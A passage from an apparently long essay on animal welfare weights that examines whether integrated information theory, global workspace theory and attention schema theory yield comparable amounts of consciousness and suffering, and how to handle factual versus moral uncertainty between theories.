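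Dehaene also cites an experiment in which Pieter Roelfsema's team showed macaques a dot so faint that they only sometimes saw it, and recorded from the visual and prefrontal cortex. The visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Prefrontal neurons ignited when the monkeys reported it, even on trials with no dot.

Victor Lamme, who defends the rival recurrent processing theory, interprets ignition differently in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*. He thinks that signals passing back and forth within the visual cortex are enough for an experience, and that wider activity makes the experience available for report. By varying the criterion for a response in his experiments with monkeys, he could separate this local activity from what the animals reported. If he is right, the sharp step in prefrontal activity marks when a monkey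 can report a dot, and the experience itself may start earlier and build up gradually.

All of this evidence concerns whether a person or monkey notices something brief or faint. Even if access is all-or-none, experiences can differ in intensity. People feel both mild itches and severe burns, and on GWT both have entered the workspace. They must therefore differ in the information itself or in what happens to it afterwards, such as how long it stays, how much detail it includes or how many other processes it influences. Researchers could measure any of these, but the claim that consciousness is broadcasting does not imply which one is the intensity of a pain. If access is graded, partial access to a severe pain might be a milder pain, or it might be a vaguer impression of a pain that is just as bad.

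Dehaene applies the theory to emotion too. On his account, someone is conscious of a face, of having made an error or of being sad only if that information is in the workspace. GWT therefore sets a condition that a hen's pain must meet to be conscious, but it does not explain why the pain feels bad. The workspace can broadcast the colour of a wall as well as an injury to a leg, so broadcasting alone cannot make an experience unpleasant.

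### Attention Schema Theory

AST, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed with colleagues, explains awareness as something that a brain attributes to itself. A brain attends to some signals by processing them more deeply than others. To control its attention, it uses a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it uses a rough model of the body to control the limbs. The schema leaves out neurons and the competition between signals, and represents attention to an apple as a kind of mental grasp of the apple. Relying on this model, people report that they are aware of the apple.

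Graziano and Webb presented the theory in 2015 as "a mechanistic account of subjective awareness". It explains why people are convinced that they are aware of things, but it does not provide a scale for comparing how aware different beings are.

Under attention schema theory, a system must have selective attention and a model of that attention, called an attention schema, to be conscious. Two animals could therefore track a predator equally well even if only one of them is conscious. Mudrik and colleagues point out that researchers cannot currently tell whether a system has an attention schema, or when it is using one.

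On AST, the strength of awareness could mean several things, including the strength of the attention itself. The relevant quantity seems to be the strength of awareness in the schema, because AST identifies consciousness with the attribution, and the schema can misrepresent the attention. If a brain attends strongly to a pain while its schema represents the attention as weak, the awareness would then be weak.

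However, a schema can represent intense awareness without containing a large amount of anything, just as a map can represent a tall mountain without being tall. Suppose a hen's schema has only two settings, weak and strong, while a human's has a hundred. One could say that a hen at the strong setting is as aware as a human at setting 100, since each is at its maximum, or that the hen is less aware, since its model is cruder. The idea that awareness is the content of a model is compatible with both answers.

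AST doesn't explain valence either. Someone can give the same undivided attention to a toothache, a joke or a chess problem, and the schema would represent a strong awareness each time, so the badness of the toothache must come from something else.

### Have experiments ruled any of them out?

The donor could set some of these difficulties aside if experiments had eliminated two of the theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of IIT against the neuronal version of GWT. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of both theories agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers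 scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

IIT's proponents predicted that the brain represents what a person sees mainly at the back, and GWT's proponents predicted that the prefrontal cortex represents it too. Using electrode recordings, the team could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from posterior activity and about 70% from prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50%. They could also easily use posterior activity to tell which way a face was turned, but they found no sign of this in the prefrontal recordings. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy was 35%, against 33% for guessing, and even that small difference may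 have come from signals leaking from elsewhere. The participants could plainly see which way the faces were turned, so the prefrontal cortex may represent only part of what people experience.

IIT and GWT also led to different predictions about timing. According to IIT, posterior activity should last as long as the experience. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 showed activity that tracked how long the image was on the screen, and IIT passed by the agreed criteria. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even if the face was still on the screen. GWT's proponents predicted one ignition when the image appeared and another when it disappeared and the workspace updated. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

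The theories also differ on which areas should synchronise. IIT implies sustained synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that recognise faces and objects. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony, which they regard as the most direct challenge to the theory. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against GWT's second ignition, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. GWT's proponents predicted synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, which appeared only in an exploratory analysis.

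The Cogitate team tested proposals about where and when each mechanism operates in the brain, because integrated information and a global workspace are difficult to test directly. Proponents of either theory can therefore revise those proposals and keep its core claim. Dehaene already says that equating the workspace with the prefrontal cortex is a common error. He also cites work in which Marie Bellet and colleagues identified which picture a monkey had seen from recordings of neurons in its prefrontal cortex. The Cogitate team found no information about identity there, but it had no recordings of single neurons.

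Animal studies may help with that gap. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set out experiments on both theories in non-human primates and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of one of IIT's most distinctive claims, that differences in wiring should distort how space looks even where neurons are inactive. It says the results will be most informative about IIT. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) explains why such tests can be more informative about one theory than another. A theory that is not the experiment's main target may need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so its proponents lose little confidence in it if the prediction fails.

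Ruling out theories is likely to be slow. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025), there are more than two dozen theories, and each adversarial project takes years to test a few of them. Cogitate did not test AST. The 2026 review *Consciousness in the Brain* concludes that no theory yet fully explains consciousness. A credence near 1 in IIT, GWT or AST would be hard to justify on this evidence.

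These experiments also have little to do with pain or pleasure. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined a selection of studies that tested theories using particular conscious contents. None of the studies used contents with a positive or negative valence by their main criteria, though 6 of 57 experiments did by their loosest. They caution that the selection doesn't represent the whole field, but the Cogitate images of faces, objects and letters fit the pattern. Even a clear win for one theory would have shown very little about what makes an experience bad.

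### From an amount of consciousness to an amount of welfare

A person in a warm bath and a person with a broken leg, both wide awake, could have the same Φ, have one thing each in the workspace, and represent themselves as fully aware. You couldn't tell from this which of them is suffering. To measure valence with any of the three theories, the donor has to add a theory of valence.

IIT comes closest to avoiding this, because it implies that a pain is some part of a cause–effect structure. Once researchers had identified that part, they could try adding up φ within it. Suppose the total is 10 for a human whose Φ is 100, and 5 for a hen whose Φ is 10. The hen's pain is half as bad as the human's if the total matters, but five times as bad if what matters is the share of the experience that pain takes up, which is 50% for the hen and 10% for the human. This is the same disagreement as in the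 case of Harry's knee and Sam's shock, and knowing φ for every part of both brains would not resolve it. Relations also bind the pain to everything else in the experience, so it is unclear which values of φ to include. And φ is never negative, so the total would not distinguish a pain from a pleasure.

If welfare were multiplied by the whole of Φ, so that a being with twice the Φ suffered twice as much from the same injury, the consequences would be extreme. A system of three units can have at most 127 relations and a system of six at most about nine quintillion, though real networks may have far fewer. Still, the two six-unit networks differed in Φ by a factor of nearly 900, and few people would conclude that a pain in one would be 900 times as bad as a pain in the other.

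For GWT, the extra theory would have to identify which broadcasts are unpleasant and how unpleasant they are. For AST, it would have to do the same for the things a brain represents itself as aware of. Some candidate theories try to derive valence from errors in the brain's predictions, but Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige regard these and other candidates as unsettled proposals. They also doubt that valence is a single quantity, because liking something and wanting it depend on different brain chemistry and anatomy. In pain research, detecting an injury, giving something up to avoid it and feeling it as bad are also separable.

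The donor therefore has to consider six combinations of the three theories of consciousness and two theories of valence, each of which could assign a different welfare value to the same broken leg.

| | IIT | GWT | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What consciousness is | A system's cause–effect structure | Broadcasting information to many specialised processes | Awareness that a brain attributes to itself, using a model of its own attention |
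| Which systems have it | Almost all matter to a minimal degree; highly integrated systems to a greater one | Systems with a global workspace, probably including monkeys and crows | Systems with selective attention and a model of it, probably not including fish |
| What comes in degrees | Φ, which has no defined value for a brain | Perhaps not access itself, but the duration, detail and influence of a broadcast | Perhaps the strength of the represented awareness, or the detail of the model |
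| Where valence would come from | An unidentified part of the structure | The content of the broadcast | The thing attended to |
| Amount of valence without an added theory | None | None | None |

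## Can a quantity in one theory be converted into a quantity in another?

Suppose the donor adds a theory of valence to IIT, GWT and AST, so that each assigns a number to the pain of the human's broken leg. The donor still has to find out whether a number from one theory stands for more or less pain than a number from another.

Some participants in the debate over moral weights argue that nothing within the theories could settle whether a quantity in one can be converted into a quantity in another. According to IIT, an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. On GWT it is information that a workspace broadcasts, and on AST it is something a brain attributes to itself using a model of its attention. An experience can't be identical to all three, so at most one of the theories is right about what consciousness is. If GWT is true, brains still have cause–effect structures, but the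 amount of structure isn't an amount of experience.

But rival theories can share a measure. In the eighteenth century, some people thought heat was a fluid and others thought it was the motion of particles. At most one side was right, but both could measure the heat a body gave off by weighing the ice it melted. That measure came from outside both theories. The argument from exclusive foundations is that no shared measure comes from inside the theories of consciousness. One way to test this is to try the most promising candidate measures.

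### What a conversion needs

A number may have a meaning only within the system that produced it. For example, nobody can convert 80 degrees Fahrenheit into euros, because no temperature is an amount of money. It makes more sense to ask whether the best Scrabble player is better at Scrabble than the best chess player is at chess, but it isn't obvious how to answer. Participants in the debate over moral weights call this the metric locality problem. They raised it for rival moral theories, and it applies equally to rival theories of consciousness.

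Celsius and Fahrenheit show what a successful conversion requires. The two scales agree at −40 degrees, and a difference of 100 degrees Celsius is a difference of 180 degrees Fahrenheit, so F + 40 = 1.8 × (C + 40), which simplifies to F = 1.8C + 32. Two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, are enough to determine the conversion because both scales are linear.

The welfare scales of different theories may already share one point, zero. On hedonism, a being with no experiences has zero welfare, whichever theory of consciousness is true. Which beings have no experiences depends on the theory (on AST, fish probably have none), but zero means the same thing in each. If both scales are linear, an amount in A-units is a constant c times the equivalent amount in B-units, and one more shared point would determine c.

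The donor's human suffers 10 A-units if theory A is true and 400 B-units if theory B is true. Let c be the number of A-units that one B-unit is worth. If c is 1/40, the two amounts are equal and the conversion factor, k, is 1. If c is ½, the 400 B-units are worth 200 A-units and k is 20. Both values of c are compatible with the shared zero.

Converting with two shared points also assumes that welfare rises linearly with a theory's quantity. If welfare rose with the square of the quantity, or levelled off as the quantity grew, the donor would need to know the shape of the curve as well as the two points.

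### Bits

All three theories concern the processing of information, but they differ on what information is, which makes it hard to use the bit as a common unit. Barrett and colleagues explain that IIT's calculations treat all of a system's states as equally likely beforehand, even if some occur far more often than others. Suppose a neuron is on 90% of the time, and a second neuron always copies it. To an engineer, learning that the first neuron is on provides log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because it was likely anyway. In IIT, the first neuron's effect on the second still has a strength of 1, as in the earlier example of two units.

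*An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contrast between information as a message, which GWT is about, and information as a system's own causal structure, which IIT is about. Even if the two kinds of bit were the same, equal numbers of bits need not imply equal welfare, since a broadcast might not be about anything good or bad.

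### One mechanism under several descriptions

The premise that at most one theory is true can be challenged. Storm and colleagues, who favour different theories, argue that several of them describe the same brain processes at different scales and may be partly compatible. They compare five theories, including IIT and the neuronal version of GWT but not AST.

Their case draws on layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which are large neurons deep in the cortex. One part of such a neuron mainly receives incoming signals, such as those from the senses, and another part mainly receives feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Experiments, mostly in rodents, suggest that the two parts work together during wakefulness and become uncoupled under anaesthesia. According to dendritic integration theory, one of the five theories, this coupling allows activity to circulate between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure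 beneath it. If that is right, uncoupling the two parts should sharply reduce Φ and also stop activity from spreading through the workspace.

A single cellular switch would then affect both quantities. Suppose that in a wide-awake human Φ is 100 and some measure of the broadcast is 50, and that both fall to nearly zero under anaesthesia. The donor could treat 100 and 50 as the missing shared point, but only by assuming they represent the same amount of welfare.

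Someone might make that assumption because they think IIT and GWT are both true. They then have a combined theory and don't need an exchange rate to handle uncertainty between the two. They still need a rule for beings that have the two quantities in different proportions than humans do, such as a hen with a tenth of the human's Φ and half of the human's broadcast. The human case is less helpful to someone who thinks only one of the theories is true. They know that the two quantities occur together in a human brain, but not how much welfare the human has if Φ is what matters compared with if broadcast is what matters.

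Storm and colleagues accept that deep differences remain. IIT is the only one of their five theories on which silent neurons contribute to an experience. The other four explain consciousness by what a brain does, such as distributing information or making predictions. Researchers can therefore agree about the pyramidal neurons but still disagree about which property of the brain is the experience. Adding AST would make unification harder, because attention and consciousness are separate processes according to recurrent processing theory, one of the five.

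Proponents of IIT could remove the conflict with GWT by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, which identifies every experience with the theory's quantities, from weak IIT, which uses integration and related ideas to explain consciousness only in certain experimental settings. Weak IIT is compatible with GWT, but it does not provide an amount of experience for a hen or any other being outside those settings. To apply IIT to hens, the donor would need the universal claim that makes it a rival to GWT.

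### A marker that fits several theories

Researchers can measure the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, so it might seem a more practical bridge between theories. They summarise the response in a number called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the steps. Researchers use scalp electrodes to record the 300 milliseconds after the pulse, work out which parts of the cortex responded and when, and write the result as a grid of ones and zeros. They then compress the grid, as a computer compresses a file. A repetitive pattern compresses well and gives a low score.

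According to *‘Consciousnessoids’*, a response can score low either because it stays near the site of the pulse or because it spreads widely but looks much the same everywhere. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* cites scores of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for those in a minimally conscious state. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports that researchers generally take a score below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

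IIT inspired PCI, but Barrett and colleagues think the results arguably fit GWT just as well. Storm and colleagues consider PCI compatible in principle with all five theories they discuss. Proponents of rival theories could therefore use it to agree on which unresponsive patients are probably conscious.

This agreement doesn't provide a way to convert welfare under one theory into welfare under another. Body temperature and pulse both tend to rise with a fever, so a doctor can roughly estimate one from the other, but that doesn't make 39 degrees and 100 beats per minute equal amounts of anything. Similarly, if PCI rose and fell with both Φ and the strength of a broadcast, researchers could predict one quantity from the other without learning how much welfare either represents.

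PCI is also a poor measure of welfare in its own right. Like Φ, it does not show whether an experience is good or bad. A higher score also does not always mean more consciousness. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* explains that a score of 1 represents a completely random or fragmented system and that ordinary wakefulness scores somewhere in the middle.

Researchers calibrated the index on human brains. They have also used related measures in rodents and in slices of cortex, where Storm and colleagues consider them useful for studying mechanisms but not for inferring consciousness. *‘Consciousnessoids’* discusses applying PCI to cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Suppose an organoid scored 0.4, like a minimally conscious patient. A proponent of IIT might see this as evidence of some integrated information. A proponent of GWT could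 reply that the organoid has no specialised processes to receive a broadcast, and a proponent of AST that it has no model of attention. The three quantities may correlate in adult humans because they have all the relevant mechanisms, but that is no reason to expect the same correlation in organoids or hens.

### Dividing by the human maximum

A simpler method divides each quantity by the highest value a human reaches on the same theory. Every theory then gives the human a maximum of 1, and the units cancel. If a human's maximum is 200 units on one theory and a hen's is 20, the hen's maximum becomes 0.1.

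Suppose a human scores 1 on each of IIT, GWT and AST, while another being scores 10 on IIT, ½ on GWT and 0 on AST. Suppose also that each theory's quantity measures welfare, so that the being's maximum welfare is ten times a human's if IIT is true, half if GWT is true and zero if AST is true. With equal credence in each theory, the being's average score is 3.5, so it appears to matter 3.5 times as much as a human.

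With h1, h2 and h3 as the human's maximum welfare under IIT, GWT and AST, in a common unit, the earlier formula gives the ratio of the being's expected maximum to the human's as

(10h1 + ½h2) / (h1 + h2 + h3).

The scores place no restriction on h1, h2 and h3, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Human maximum under IIT, GWT and AST | Being's expected maximum, relative to the human's |
|---|---|
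| 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| 20, 1, 1 | 9.1 |
| 1, 20, 1 | 0.91 |
| 1, 1, 20 | 0.48 |

All four rows are consistent with the same scores. In the third row, the being has as much welfare if GWT is true as if IIT is true, since half of 20 equals ten times 1. If h2 were any larger, the being would have more welfare under GWT, which gives it a score of ½, than under IIT, which gives it a score of 10. Only the zero can be compared across theories, and only because we have assumed that zero welfare means the same in each.

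Averaging the scores therefore amounts to choosing the first row. This may be reasonable, because the human has the same experiences whichever theory is true, but that reason comes from a claim about human experience, not from the scores.

The method also assumes that a human has the most welfare when the theory's quantity is highest. A person might reach their highest Φ while calmly looking at a complicated landscape. Their worst pain might take up so much of their attention that they experience little else, which would lower their Φ. A hen's Φ as a fraction of the human maximum would then be a poor measure of how bad its worst pain is.

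### Neuron counts and just-noticeable differences

The same difficulty arises for measures of how intense an experience is, even if everyone agrees on a theory of consciousness. One proposal is to count the relevant neurons. Another is to count the just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a being can detect, between no pain and the worst pain it can feel.

These measures can give very different answers. Suppose a rat has a thousandth as many relevant neurons as a human, and can distinguish 20 steps of pain where a human can distinguish 50. If intensity is proportional to the number of neurons, the rat's worst pain is 0.1% as intense as the human's. If each step adds the same amount of pain in both species, the figure is 40%. To average these figures, one has to decide how intense the human's worst pain is under the neuron measure compared with the step measure.

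Researchers could count the rat's steps by training it to respond to small changes in a stimulus, but they still wouldn't know how much each step hurts. A rat's 20 steps might cover the same range of feeling as a human's 50, in which case each of the rat's steps would be two and a half times as large. Anyone who counts every step equally assumes that the steps are the same size in both species.

Neuron counts leave a similar gap. Intensity could be proportional to the number of neurons, to its square root or to its square. If we set the human's intensity at 1, the rat's is 0.001, about 0.03 or 0.000001, respectively. Humans' neuron counts are too similar to provide a good test of these formulas. Someone with 10% fewer neurons than average would feel 90%, 95% or 81% of the average intensity, and nobody can compare two people's pains that precisely. A formula can therefore fit the human evidence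 and still give a rat's intensity that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Setting the human's intensity at 1 is also a choice. One could instead assume that a single neuron on its own produces the same intensity whether intensity is proportional to the number of neurons or to its square. A human, with 86 billion neurons, would then feel pain 86 billion times as intense on the squared view as on the proportional view, so k would be 86 billion. Someone with a credence of one in a million in the squared view, and the rest in the proportional view, would give the squared view about 86,000 times as much influence on the result as the proportional view. Neither view implies that the single neuron is the right point to hold constant.

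Some writers try to choose between measures by argument. Suppose a brain region that produces pain has five neurons, and two of them fire. If a surgeon removed the three silent ones, the proportion firing would rise from 40% to 100%, but the other two would send the same signals. It seems the pain could not change, so its intensity can't simply be the proportion of neurons that fire. This is persuasive on most theories of consciousness. On IIT, however, removing a silent neuron that could have fired changes the cause–effect structure, and so may change the experience. The argument works only for someone who has already rejected IIT, so it is unsuitable for comparing welfare under IIT with welfare under its rivals.

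### Whether consciousness has a single scale

Converting one theory's amount of consciousness into another's assumes that each theory has such an amount. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that states of consciousness differ along several dimensions rather than on a single scale. Their view fits the suggestion by Barrett and colleagues that supporters of IIT use several measures instead of Φ alone.

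Someone having a vivid dream may have a richer experience than someone who is awake but drowsy, while the drowsy person has more control over their thoughts and can answer a question. Suppose the dreamer scores 8 for richness and 2 for control, and the drowsy person scores 3 and 7. The dreamer is more conscious if richness counts double (18 to 13), but the drowsy person is more conscious if control counts double (17 to 12). If nothing determines the weights, neither is more conscious overall. A donor comparing two theories would need weights for the dimensions within each theory before looking for a conversion rate between the theories.

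In *Degrees of Consciousness*, the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee defends talk of degrees, arguing that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct and that most theories imply it does. If he is right, it makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, but consciousness may be a matter of degree on one theory and all-or-nothing on another. Someone uncertain between those two theories could not use degrees of consciousness as a common scale, because one theory has none.

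Welfare could still come in degrees on both theories, because a burn can hurt more than an itch even if the two experiences are equally conscious. Someone who rejects degrees of consciousness can therefore still compare pains, but can't discount a hen's pain on the grounds that the hen is less conscious than a human.

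## Is uncertainty between theories of consciousness factual or moral?

No quantity in IIT, GWT or AST determines an exchange rate between them. There may still be a correct rate that the donor doesn't know, just as a distant star has a mass that nobody has measured, or there may be no correct rate. Tomasik's argument about the elephants suggests that the answer depends on the kind of uncertainty, because he thinks averaging works for uncertainty about facts but not about values.

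A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has can still compare drugs by their average benefit, because a week of fever is equally bad whichever germ causes it. Averaging is harder for someone undecided between a view on which only suffering matters and a view on which lying is wrong in itself. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines someone who thinks a small lie is equally likely to be half as bad as a stubbed toe or twice as bad. Whether the lie or the stubbed toe is worse on average depends on which one is used as the unit, as in the elephant example, and learning more about lies or toes wouldn't obviously help.

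### One utility function or two

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In Tomasik's example, a person who measures pleasure by the firing of neurons needs only one such function. They can average the possible readings for elephants just as they could average possible temperatures for tomorrow.

The choice between counting neurons and counting individuals involves two functions. On f1, a human counts for 1 and two elephants count for ½. On f2, the human again counts for 1 but the elephants count for 2. With equal credences, the elephants come out ahead by 1.25 to 1. When Tomasik multiplies f1 by 1,000, the averages become

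human: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 = 500.5

two elephants: ½ × 500 + ½ × 2 = 251.

The human is now ahead. But someone who fully accepted f1 would make the same choices with either version, since 1,000 is twice 500 just as 1 is twice ½. Multiplying f2 by 1,000 instead would put the elephants far ahead. If a moral view is only a ranking of options, there seems to be no fact about which multiple is right.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a general form of this reasoning, which they call the arbitrary unit argument. Suppose a theory places B exactly halfway between A and C in value. On the usual interpretation, this means that getting B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. Comparisons like this show how large one difference in value is relative to another on the same theory, so they would come out the same if every difference were a thousand times larger.

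The problem can arise even without a clash of moral principles. Reducing Suffering quotes a 2013 example by AlexMennen about someone who is unsure of their preferences. They prefer C to B and B to A, and the gap between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. They can have B for certain or take a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 in both cases, C is worth 6 on average, so the gamble is worth 1.2, which beats B. If A is worth 0 and C is worth 1 in both cases, B is worth 0.3 on average and the gamble only 0.2, so B is better.

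Tomasik therefore warns against averaging the weights that different moral views give an animal. For example, a chicken might have two thirds of a human's weight on one view and a tenth on another. He would rather decide how to spend the money by bargaining between the two views.

### The factual reading

Uncertainty between IIT and GWT looks factual. MichaelStJules argued that people who weigh the welfare of animals already care about suffering, and that the theories disagree about what suffering is. If so, a donor who moves from IIT to GWT changes their mind about what suffering is but keeps the same utility function, which depends on how much suffering there is.

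The same view can be factual or moral, depending on why someone holds it. Take the view that an animal's pain matters in proportion to its number of neurons. One person may accept it because they expect animals with more neurons to feel pain more intensely. They treat the neuron count as evidence, and would ignore it if they could observe the feelings directly. Another person may think that, of two equally intense pains, the one that involves more neurons matters more. Learning more about how the pains feel would not change this person's mind. Rethink Priorities mostly treats brain size and behaviour as evidence of how intensely animals feel, whereas Tomasik treats the uncertainty in the elephants case as moral.

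IIT identifies an experience with a cause–effect structure, which is more than a claim about evidence. It is still a claim about what experience is, and the Cogitate team tested its predictions with brain scans rather than intuitions about what deserves concern.

If the uncertainty is factual, k compares two possible amounts of the same thing, so it makes sense to look for evidence about it. But the donor still doesn't know whether k is 1 or 20, because nobody has measured how bad the human's broken leg is on a scale that theories A and B share.

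### What the physical facts may leave open

Tomasik thinks that calling something suffering is partly a value judgement, and others in the debate attribute a similar view to Carl Shulman. Someone could read a complete description of the processes in an insect's brain and still not know whether any of them was suffering. On this view, the description isn't missing any facts, and people have to decide which processes they care about. Someone who is undecided between theories is therefore undecided between utility functions.

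The philosopher David Papineau's work on phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about our experiences from the inside, gives a reason to expect such gaps. We form our concept of pain from our own pains, but many physical and functional properties occur together whenever a human is in pain, and our use of the concept may not single out any one of them. If so, there may be no fact about whether a creature with only some of these properties is in pain, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

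On this account, IIT and GWT may be two ways of making a vague concept precise rather than rival answers to a factual question. If human pains always involve both an integrated structure and a broadcast, either would fit the human cases, and they would differ only for other beings.

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued that consciousness may lack special importance if materialism, the view that everything is physical, is true. Pain would then be one physical property among many similar ones. An alien might have a state that is physically different from pain but plays much the same role in its life, and it is hard to see why pain should have a significance that the alien's state lacks. If Lee is right, we might have to decide how much consciousness should matter even if we knew exactly which animals were conscious.

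Neither argument shows that every question about animal suffering is a choice of values. A vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps end, for example, but Mont Blanc is in them. Both arguments also assume materialism, which someone who thinks experiences are more than physical can reject.

### A chicken and an insect

The factual reading is more plausible for a chicken than for an insect. A chicken is a vertebrate whose brain shares an ancestry with ours. If human pain belongs to a natural kind, meaning a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it, a chicken's response to a broken leg may well belong to the same kind. Whether it does is a factual question, even if nobody knows how to answer it.

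An insect may have some ingredients of human pain and lack others. Suppose researchers discovered that a fly's brain broadcasts information about an injury to four specialised processes, whereas a human brain broadcasts it to hundreds. Proponents of GWT could agree on this and still disagree about whether four is enough for a workspace. More experiments on flies might not settle this, because the disagreement is about where to draw the line.

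Drawing that line doesn't have to be a choice of values either. If there is no fact about whether the fly suffers, the donor could treat its welfare as indeterminate. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* proposes something similar for moral theories that don't assign precise values, using a range instead of a single number. It compares this to giving the latitude of Chile as 17° to 56° south, where the range reflects the span of latitudes Chile covers rather than uncertainty about a single true latitude.

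Suppose a fly's pain ranges from nothing to a thousandth of a human's. Five hundred flies then count for at most half a human, so the donor should help the human. Five thousand flies count for anywhere between zero and five humans, so neither option is determinately better. If the donor instead thought that zero and a thousandth were equally likely to be the true value, five thousand flies would have an expected value of 2.5 humans, and the donor should help the flies.

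Factual and moral uncertainty can both arise about a single animal. Suppose the donor is unsure whether to count every broadcast of an injury in the brain as suffering, or only those the brain also represents in a model of attention, and regards this as a moral question. The donor thinks there is a 60% chance that a hen's brain broadcasts the injury and a 10% chance that it does both. If the hen's state counts as suffering, it matters half as much as a human's. The hen's expected weight is then 0.3 on the looser standard and 0.05 on the stricter one. Tomasik has no objection to either calculation, since only the facts vary within each, but he would object to averaging the two results.

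### Does moral uncertainty rule out comparison?

In his rescaling argument, Tomasik assumes that multiplying a utility function by 1,000 leaves the moral view unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues reject this assumption. They imagine Thomas, who believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient. He later decides that the two are equally valuable. He may have concluded that rationality adds nothing, and so value human welfare less than before, or that animals are rational in the sense that matters, and so value animal welfare more.

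Thomas would rank every option the same way on either new view, but the stakes are ten times as high on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues call the higher-stakes view an amplified version of the other. They can distinguish between the two because a moral view includes both a ranking of options and an explanation of why things are valuable.

People also seem to make such comparisons in ordinary conversation. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. This description makes sense, even though it compares how wrong the same act is on two moral views.

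If explanations matter, two moral views that value something for the same reasons may share a unit of value. An example from the debate over moral weights compares hedonism with "hedonism+", a theory on which both pleasure and personal autonomy are valuable. Pleasure has the same value relative to pain on both theories, and for the same reasons, so it is natural to conclude that a given pleasure has the same value on both. We can then work out the value of autonomy from how much pleasure it is worth giving up for autonomy on hedonism+.

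Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, gives a similar example in more detail. Clara is certain that pleasure is valuable in itself, but unsure whether beauty is. Let p be her credence that only pleasure is valuable. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty is valuable. The expected value of an option O is then

EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

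If p is 0.6, an option with 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons has an expected value of 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, so it is better than an option with 15 hedons and no beauty. Tarsney adds that a third theory can link two theories that have nothing in common. Someone who is unsure whether only pleasure, only knowledge, or both are valuable can use the exchange rate from the view that both are.

MacAskill and colleagues apply similar reasoning to animals. They compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and values each animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the animal-inclusive theory. More is at stake on the animal-inclusive theory, but the humans are worth 100 on both. If both theories were instead scaled to run from 0 for an empty world to 100 for this one, the humans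 would be worth only 20 on the animal-inclusive theory. Human units may therefore be defensible even for a largely moral disagreement, such as the one between Karnofsky's animal-inclusive and human-centric views, provided that the two views agree about why human welfare matters.

Tarsney warns that the shared value must have the same basis on both theories. Suppose Clara accepts the pleasure-only view only if moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, and the broader view only if morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. Pleasure is valuable on both views, but she has no obvious reason to think it is equally valuable. A similar problem arises for IIT and GWT on the moral reading. If certain cause–effect structures matter morally on one view and certain broadcasts matter morally on the other, a human's broken leg is bad on both, but for different reasons.

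Katzke, in *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law*, argues that overlap can never justify a comparison if moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Suppose everyone's wellbeing is valuable on one theory, and everyone's except Richard Nixon's is valuable on another. Katzke holds that the theories disagree about what value is, even for Barack Obama, whose wellbeing both count as valuable, because one assigns value to wellbeing and the other to "non-Nixonian wellbeing". This may be too strict. One could also describe the second theory as assigning value to wellbeing for the usual reasons and making an exception for Nixon, and which description is better depends on why it leaves him out.

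According to Tarsney, the distinction between factual and moral uncertainty doesn't determine what we can compare. Someone with no moral uncertainty may still be unable to weigh a duty to defend their country against a duty to care for a sick relative. He suggests grouping moral theories into "comparability classes", within which shared content makes comparisons possible. A donor could average within each class and use some other method between classes.

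### When the overlaps disagree

Two theories may overlap in more than one place. In 2009, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli proposed finding a common unit by looking for ratios on which two theories agree. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* states his rule for three outcomes, x, y and z. If

[u1(x) − u1(y)] / [u1(y) − u1(z)] = [u2(x) − u2(y)] / [u2(y) − u2(z)],

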